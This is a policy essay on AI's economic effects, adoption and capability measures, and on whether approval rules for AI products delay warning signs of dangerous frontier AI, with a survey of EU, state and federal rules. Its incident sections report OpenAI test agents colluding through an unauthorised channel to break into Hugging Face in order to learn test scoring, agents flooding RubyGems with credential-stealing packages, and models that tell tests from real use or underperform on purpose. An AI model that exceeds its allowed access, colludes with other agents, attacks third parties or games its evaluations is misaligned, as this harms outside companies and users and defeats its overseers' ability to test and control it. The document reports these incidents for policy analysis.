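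Productivity rose 2.4% over the whole year. Since late 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to its long-run average after a poor decade. AI can't explain most of that recovery, because much of it happened before businesses had generative AI.

According to the BLS release, workers received 52.7% of the value of output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. One would expect this share to fall if machines were replacing people, but other things can also lower it, including unusually high profits.

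Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that rising productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in a fast-growing economy. In her account, economists and policymakers expect AI to raise productivity but have not yet found that it has.

Businesses report much the same. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged about an hour and a half a week. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year, which would be hard to see in national statistics.

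The U.S. Census Bureau has asked businesses twice whether AI changed their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 71% of firms that had replaced some tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

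### Sales and adoption

Developers' revenue is a better sign than investment, because customers mostly pay for AI they can already use. Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, tracks the share of its customers that pay AI companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that this share passed half by September 2026. The share paying OpenAI had levelled off since late 2025, while the share paying Anthropic began growing much faster in early 2026 and became the largest of any provider Ramp tracks. These figures count paying businesses rather than dollars, so they would not change if a customer started spending ten times as much.

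AI revenue could grow enormously without much effect on national output. American output is a little over $31 trillion a year, so $100 billion of annual AI sales would equal about 0.3% of it. Most of those sales would also be costs for other businesses. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and produces the same legal work for the same fees, the AI company's contribution to output rises by up to $1 million and the law firm's falls by $1 million. Total output increases only when the AI or the people it frees produce something extra.

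AI adoption figures vary widely depending on what a survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right because large firms adopt AI most, and firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

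The official series also has two breaks. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", which sharply raised reported use. In October 2026 a presidential order led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Between those changes, reported use rose from 17.3% of businesses to 24.6%, an increase of about two-fifths in eleven months (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

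### Industries with and without approval

If prior approval were the main obstacle, health care should lag well behind industries that can use AI freely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives AI use rates for several industries in spring 2026, and the health care figure comes from Kent Applied's table of the same survey.

| Industry | Businesses using AI | Prior approval for AI products |
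|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and publishing | 39.7% | Rare |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Rare |
| Health care and social assistance | About 22% | Common for diagnosis and treatment |
| All industries | 19.8% | Varies |
| Retail | About 14% | Rare |

AI use in health care was slightly above average and well above that in retail, where shops rarely need permission to use AI. By early October, health care's rate had reached 27.6%, compared with 24.6% for all businesses, though the lead almost disappeared after the bureau reworded the question. Nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. The FDA regulates medical devices in both settings, so approval is unlikely to explain that gap.

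The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks US industries by AI use. Information, professional services, education and finance are far ahead of agriculture, transport and construction. Many workers in law and education need government licences, yet their industries are among the leaders. Adoption seems to depend mainly on whether people work with text and data or with physical things.

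Approval requirements could block the most valuable medical uses of AI without lowering these adoption rates, because a clinic that uses a chatbot to write letters counts as an AI user even if the law bars it from using the same model to diagnose patients. Ramp's data give some support to this suspicion, since they put health care below both manufacturing and retail in the share of businesses that pay for AI. But the data leave out free tools and AI built into other software, so they would miss a clinic that gets its AI through its medical records system. Ramp's customers may also differ from typical businesses.

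The industry categories also make the comparison less clear. Allen points out that drug companies count as manufacturers and many medical research firms as professional services.

The lack of effects in lightly regulated industries is more informative. According to Tabarrok, at least 92% of businesses in every industry except information said AI had left their headcount unchanged. The information industry uses AI the most and needs little approval, so an effect should appear there first, and one has begun to appear. But approval can't explain why that effect is still so small. According to JBizNews, nearly 82% of firms with fewer than five employees, presumably counting only those that did not use AI, said it was "not applicable" to their business.

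### Tests of ability

Direct tests of AI don't need a regulator's permission. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

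A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, and companies usually need something more dependable before they can hand over work without supervision. The test tasks are also mostly in software and have answers that can be checked. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Reliable performance was also improving quickly, but from a much lower level. This is one reason, unrelated to regulation, for the gap between test results and economic effects.

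The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), is closer to ordinary business. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

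Clients rarely need a permit to use AI for this kind of work, so the index measures how much AI could do in a part of the economy already open to it. The result suggests that freelance income should soon change a great deal. Third-quarter statistics could not have shown that change, because the quarter ended 40 days before Anthropic published the result. The economic signs lag behind the direct ones partly because it takes time to use a new model and then count what it produced.

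In mathematics, AI settled questions that had been open for decades. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), although who deserves credit for the method is disputed. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. That conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which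 was probably the most famous open question in mathematics.

A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of an AI's ability because a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the company that announces it. But a proof adds almost nothing to measured output. AI could become better than every living mathematician without changing the economic growth rate, even in a country with no regulators. Mathematics also gives exact feedback, which most jobs do not, so success there may exaggerate how well AI would do elsewhere.

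### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most direct warning sign is harmful behaviour by an AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

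OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That is less alarming than a plan to escape human control, but it is still alarming that hundreds of agents worked together against a real company over something as minor as a test score.

The agents were in internal use, so their abilities led to a break-in without any approval stage. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that dangerous AI needs no permit, but it undermines his conclusion that people would see nothing unusual beforehand, because the break-in was public within weeks, while the economy was still growing at an ordinary rate.

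### Who noticed

The strongest objection to the approval argument is that people who act on tests, proofs and incidents do not need to wait for AI's effects to appear in the economy. Kokotajlo's doubts about using economic output to measure takeoff support this objection.

People outside the field noticed how fast AI was developing. By late February 2026, METR's chart of time horizons had reached the general news. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that the latest result had turned the mood from "feverish to panicked". An AP-NORC poll in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that most American adults held that view.

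The reaction to staff resignations is more informative because of its timing. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) describes how, by early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

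For almost all of September, the official estimate of growth in the latest quarter was 1.5%. BEA raised it to 2.2% on the last day of the month. So the public became more worried about AI while the economy looked slightly weak, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that people rely on economic signs.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which it alleged was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state did not need evidence of faster growth to bring the case.

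### Whether a changed economy would persuade more people

Someone who takes the approval argument seriously can reply that people can think AI is developing too fast without expecting a takeoff within a few years, and that a surge of interest may fade by the next month. The Associated Press described the November midterm elections as dominated by the cost of living.

A voter who hears about time horizons has to trust METR, understand what the measure means and accept that performance on software tasks is evidence about the rest of life. The Remote Labor Index score came from the company selling the model. Specialists can and do dispute every such number. But people would need no explanation of a changed economy if their own jobs, wages and bills were changing. Finance ministries and central banks already watch statistics on these and have the power to respond.

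The direct signs also depend partly on what developers disclose and on whether the tests work. Some companies keep their strongest models unreleased, so outsiders can't test them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. An economic sign would be a useful check, because a company can't easily hide its effect on a whole industry.

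Economic change would reach people whom benchmarks don't reach, but this reply works only if they would see the change as a warning. The press treated growth of 4.3% as news about interest rates and the strength of the economy. In the days before the midterms, Brown described the earlier figure of 3.4% as a "powerful bragging point" for the president. Moderate AI-driven growth would probably be popular, and a government benefiting from it might be less willing to slow AI down. Job losses would alarm people more, but AI could raise output for some time without causing many.

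Growth of 10% or 15% a year would be much harder to treat as ordinary good news. To hide a really persuasive sign from the public, approval rules would have to suppress growth this fast. Under fairly generous assumptions, they would delay it by only about five months.

### What modest growth says about approval

If approval delays are holding back beneficial AI, we would expect AI's abilities to improve quickly while the economy grows modestly. We would expect the same if adoption lags for other reasons, or if AI is less useful at work than it appears in tests. Because the pattern is equally likely under all three explanations, it is not evidence that approval delays are the cause.

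Small effects in industries that need no permits, such as information, finance and retail, are evidence for adoption lag over approval delays. Suppose, as an invented example, that such effects have a 20% probability if approval delays are the main cause and an 80% probability if adoption lag is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing these effects, give approval delays a 20% chance of being the main cause.

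The productivity figures put a rough limit on how much of AI's effect approval delays could have hidden so far. Since 2019, productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than it did from 2007 to 2019. In the earlier example, where AI's gain doubles every year and 30% of it waits three years for approval, 74% of the gain is visible. If AI caused the entire 0.8-point improvement, which is a very generous assumption, it would have added about 1.1 points a year without the wait. The hidden 0.3 points would be less than 25% of the amount by which the BLS revised its estimate for a single quarter.

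This limit does not apply if AI's greatest value so far lies in a few products that companies are not yet allowed to sell. Adoption surveys and productivity figures would not capture a drug that would transform medicine, or a general medical system that companies have not dared to submit to the FDA. They would look the same if AI could not produce such products at all, so only evidence about the products themselves could show whether it can.

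## Which rules reach dangerous capabilities

The argument about approval delays works only if the law treats useful and dangerous AI differently. A company has to wait for the FDA before it can sell a diagnostic device, and for two state agencies before it can run a paid robotaxi service in California. In December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States required a developer to get permission before training a frontier model or using one internally.

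| Rule | Before training | During internal use | Before release | Prior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the regulator | Uncertain unless the model is meant for sale in the EU | Testing and risk assessment | No |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | Quarterly summaries of any risk assessments | Published report on the model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework | Reports of serious incidents | Published information on safety | No |
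| US federal policy | Nothing | Voluntary controls and audits | Up to 30 days of voluntary government access | Not formally |
| Medical device | Nothing | Rules apply if patients take part in tests | FDA authorisation for most diagnostic AI | Yes |
| California robotaxi | Nothing | Permit to test on public roads | Permits from two agencies | Yes |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations does so. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict or withdraw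 a model, but developers don't need its approval before release.

It is unclear how far the act applies to models that companies use internally. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the act essentially covers models that a company has put on the EU market. Some lawyers think a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development. Read literally, the act does not cover a model that the company never plans to sell.

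An internal OpenAI model that the company said it did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for the duty to report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no such duty in Europe.

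Even for a model on the market, the act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

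### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law sets no minimum standard of safety, but these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model.

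Unlike the European act, SB 53 clearly covers internal use. Every three months, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less. The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain.

Its duty to report incidents is narrow too. Stolen model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. Another category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require physical harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore escape its test environment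 and hack another company without the developer having to report it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Even that ban would not have required prior approval, because the company would have made the first judgement about its own model.

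### Federal policy

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The order told three agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Public release usually follows the partner stage, so the total wait can exceed 30 days.

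Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the executive order prohibits a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Critics think one exists anyway. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Outsiders can't easily check, because the government finalised the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what was still unknown, including which models the framework covers.

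The government can press a company that declines, partly because it is a major customer for many AI developers. In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. In June the government went further and temporarily banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". These actions weaken the claim that developers need nobody's permission.

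Even if the critics are right that the 30-day review is compulsory in practice, it would begin only when a company was ready to share its model. The company could train the model and use it internally for a year before then. Models would be selected for review by their hacking skills, so one that was dangerous mainly because it could help with biological weapons might not qualify. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

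A separate agreement does cover what happens inside companies. On 29 September, the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. The pact includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

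The pact is not legally binding, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the parties agreed on dates for four of its goals. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Audits could reveal a dangerous model that a company has not released, but that depends on what the auditors may examine and publish. Companies that choose their own auditors can also choose lenient ones.

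Congress could change these rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A June House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress gave the government power over releases and cancelled SB 53's duties on internal use, officials would have more control over the sale of dangerous models but would learn less about unreleased ones.

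### Models that companies keep to themselves

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than any they sold. Many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

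Withholding a model reduces its visible economic effects, as approval delay does, but in every industry at once. In the earlier estimate, a three-year approval delay on 30% of AI's gain made the economic signal about five months late. If companies held back every new model for six months, the signal from those models would be six months late. Companies that withhold models out of caution, or to keep an advantage, could therefore hide more than the FDA does.

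The effect is probably smaller at present because businesses are far from making full use of the models they can already buy, so they lose little when a newer one is delayed. Unreleased models also leave evidence outside the economy. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May, and another led the attack on Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI chose to announce the proof and could have kept it secret.

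The clearest limits on internal work in 2026 were voluntary. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

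OpenAI also now reviews each model before staff can use it outside research, and again before release. This is the nearest thing to prior approval for internal use, but OpenAI is approving its own models. It can change the procedure when a competitor gets ahead, and outsiders can't challenge the change in court.

The September pause also lasted only eleven days, which is about a tenth of a doubling if time horizons double every 3.6 months. That was long enough for OpenAI to fix a particular fault, but it gave the public hardly any more time to notice a takeoff.

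### Whether delaying products slows the danger

The same companies often develop both useful products and dangerous capabilities, which the argument so far has treated as separate. If approval delays reduce a developer's income, the developer may have less to spend on its next frontier model, which would delay the dangers along with the warning signs.

How much approval rules delay dangerous capabilities depends on who pays for the research. Suppose 25% of AI's future profits must wait three years for approval. At a 10% discount rate, the delay reduces the present value of those profits by a quarter, and of all AI profits by about 6%. Suppose investors then cut their funding by 6%, and spending would otherwise grow by 80% a year, roughly the rate the largest technology companies planned for 2026. Spending would reach any given level about six weeks later. If AI's economic gain doubled every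 year, the same rules would delay the economic signal by about four months, roughly three times as long as they would delay the danger.

The result changes if companies must pay for research out of current sales. Sales would be about 22% lower than without approval rules. If sales and research spending both doubled every year, research spending would also be four months behind. Dangerous capabilities and warning signs would then be equally late, so approval rules would not change the time between them.

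The evidence from 2026 favours the case in which investors pay in advance. Five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending before AI had much effect on the economy. This could change quickly if investors lost confidence, because developers would then depend on their existing sales. Both calculations assume that slower spending delays dangerous capabilities by the same amount, but a better training method could produce those capabilities with no extra money.

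Approval rules could even make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner if engineers who give up on medical products move to programming tools, which also help build the next AI system. Nobody seems to have measured how often engineers make this move.

### Approval for frontier models

The most direct way to remove the asymmetry is to require approval for frontier models as well. Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before release.

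In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the full range of possible harms, risks can spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for what a model does. They expect regulators to learn from milder rules and better testing methods before approval becomes practical.

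An article in Just Security points out that a drug is a compound with a known formula, whereas an AI model's behavior depends on further training, what its users type and which other systems it can reach. A regulator that tested the model alone could miss what it does when someone connects it to the internet.

Choosing when to review a model is just as difficult. Before training, a regulator has no model to test and can judge only the company's plan and precautions, but after training, the dangerous capability may already exist. The problem is milder in American drug law, which requires a research plan and results from earlier tests before the first human trial. Those tests may use animals, cells or computer simulations, but there is no equivalent for an AI model that does not exist yet.

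Requiring approval only for release could make the original problem worse. A six-month review of every frontier model would delay the economic signal by six months in every industry, while its developer could use the model internally during the review. Approval would bring the dangers and the warning signs closer together in time only if it also covered training or internal use.

An article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that licensing tends to protect established companies, because they have the expertise the regulator needs and can afford the paperwork that keeps rivals out. It argues instead for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. Liability also covers internal models, and it doesn't require legislators to agree in advance on the size of the risk. But a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe whose damage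 exceeds its assets, and compensation would come too late to serve as a warning.

Another common objection is that Chinese developers would carry on while American ones waited. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed an agreement with China that would require tests before release and limit how fast AI may automate its own development. Another article on the institute's site argues that China has little reason to accept such limits while the United States restricts China's access to chips, and suggests offering that access in return.

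### Regulating developers instead of uses

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. The rules might apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

They mainly argue that training computation is a poor guide to a model's abilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which generates a chain of reasoning before answering and performs better when it has more time to do so. Its smaller version, o1-mini, matched or beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training computation to be covered by a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. Regulators who set a computation limit would also have to decide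 whether to count failed training runs, or the computation used to make artificial training data. States could decide differently, and companies could design models to stay just below the limit.

Regulating the company avoids many of these disputes and covers what happens before a sale. For example, an inspector could check whether staff would notice an AI sabotaging safety systems, which is not a property of any single model. This proposal best fits the risk from internal use.

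One objection is that a spending threshold would miss a small company that found a much cheaper method, or a thief who copied an expensive model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the covered companies would have to do, including whether they would need a full licence or only have to file a yearly report.

### Reports on internal capabilities

If the main problem is a missing warning, the government could ask developers for it directly. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require large developers to report every quarter on specific catastrophic risks, including risks from internal models and from automated AI research. The reports would have to include any finding that a model had reached a dangerous capability or was likely to. If a risk rose well above the last reported level, the developer would have to tell the state within 24 hours.

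The institute would also require companies to report events that an observer can identify without estimating risk, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, even if no one was hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. That breadth matters because public data don't show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was large enough to fall under SB 53.

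A useful quarterly report would include the best internal model's lead over the best public one and the share of the company's computing power used for research by AI. The institute suggests both measures to technical staff who want their employers to report more than the minimum. Officials could then see the gap widening even if the company sold nothing new.

The main objection is that the company would still write the report. It could choose easy tests, or a model could perform badly on purpose. The institute would therefore give the state power to compel records and testimony and to hire outside experts. Detailed reports would also be valuable to rivals and foreign spies, so the state would have to keep much of their content secret. Secrecy matters less for a warning to officials than for one meant to persuade the public. Officials can also receive a report without acting on it, as Yudkowsky's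 example of Covid suggests.

### Faster approval of narrow uses

Governments could instead leave frontier models alone and let useful products reach the market sooner if they are closely monitored. The FDA's TEMPO pilot already does this for a few devices, and the agency has considered accepting more uncertainty before generative AI devices go on sale.

Faster approval could help patients a lot, but it would improve the warning only modestly. If approval delayed 30% of AI's gain by one year instead of three, the economic signal would arrive about two and a half months sooner, assuming the gain doubled every year. Slow adoption would still delay the signal after approval. A narrow tool that reads one kind of scan would also reveal little about whether frontier models were becoming dangerous.

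Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that safety is a serious objection to faster approval. The case also shows that monitoring can work, since the fault was discovered in use and the regulator responded within days. Faster approval is therefore safest where failures are visible, each one does limited harm, and the regulator can quickly withdraw the product. Medical AI meets these conditions less often than robotaxis do, because a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for years.

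### When delay is worth its cost

Economists have asked how fast society should adopt a technology whose dangers it does not yet understand. Their answers depend largely on how people learn about those dangers.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, even if it uses the technology little, and that some of the harm is hard to reverse. Waiting then provides information but delays the benefits, so it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly.

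Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He assumes that regulators learn mainly from real use, so waiting teaches them little and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for speed is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they discover the harm.

An invented example shows how much the value of waiting depends on this assumption. Suppose a product is worth $1 billion a year if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it worthless and cause $20 billion of harm at full use. Waiting a year gives up an expected $0.9 billion. If the flaw would come to light during that year, waiting is worthwhile because it avoids an expected $2 billion of harm. But if the flaw can be discovered only through use, waiting just loses the $0.9 billion.

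In that case, a limited release may be better than waiting. If a year of use at 5% of full scale would reveal the flaw, and harm is proportional to use, the limited release gives up about $0.86 billion compared with a full release but avoids $1.9 billion of expected harm.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a technology is either good or bad, and a company chooses how far to scale it up in each period but can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also ignore some of the harm to others, or gain more than its share if things go well.

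Koh and Sanguanmoo call the regulator's best policy an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it has learned so far. The company may scale up to that level untaxed, but no further. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or wants. If there are finitely many possible technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

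The proof relies on the company having more to gain from taking risks than society does. So if the company chooses to go slower than the limit, its reasons for caution are good enough for society too. By this reasoning, a regulator should welcome a pause like OpenAI's but should not rely on the company to decide when one is necessary.

Scaling up a technology can mean developing it or deploying it, and present law treats the two differently. Approval rules limit how widely companies may use AI in medicine, but almost nothing limits how capable their internal models may become. If the danger comes from internal models, slower medical approval delays the benefits of AI and what people would learn from using it, without reducing that danger much.

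A speed limit on frontier development would address dangerous capabilities more directly, but Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can always see how far the company's development has progressed. A state office can't determine this from quarterly summaries of whatever the company chose to assess.
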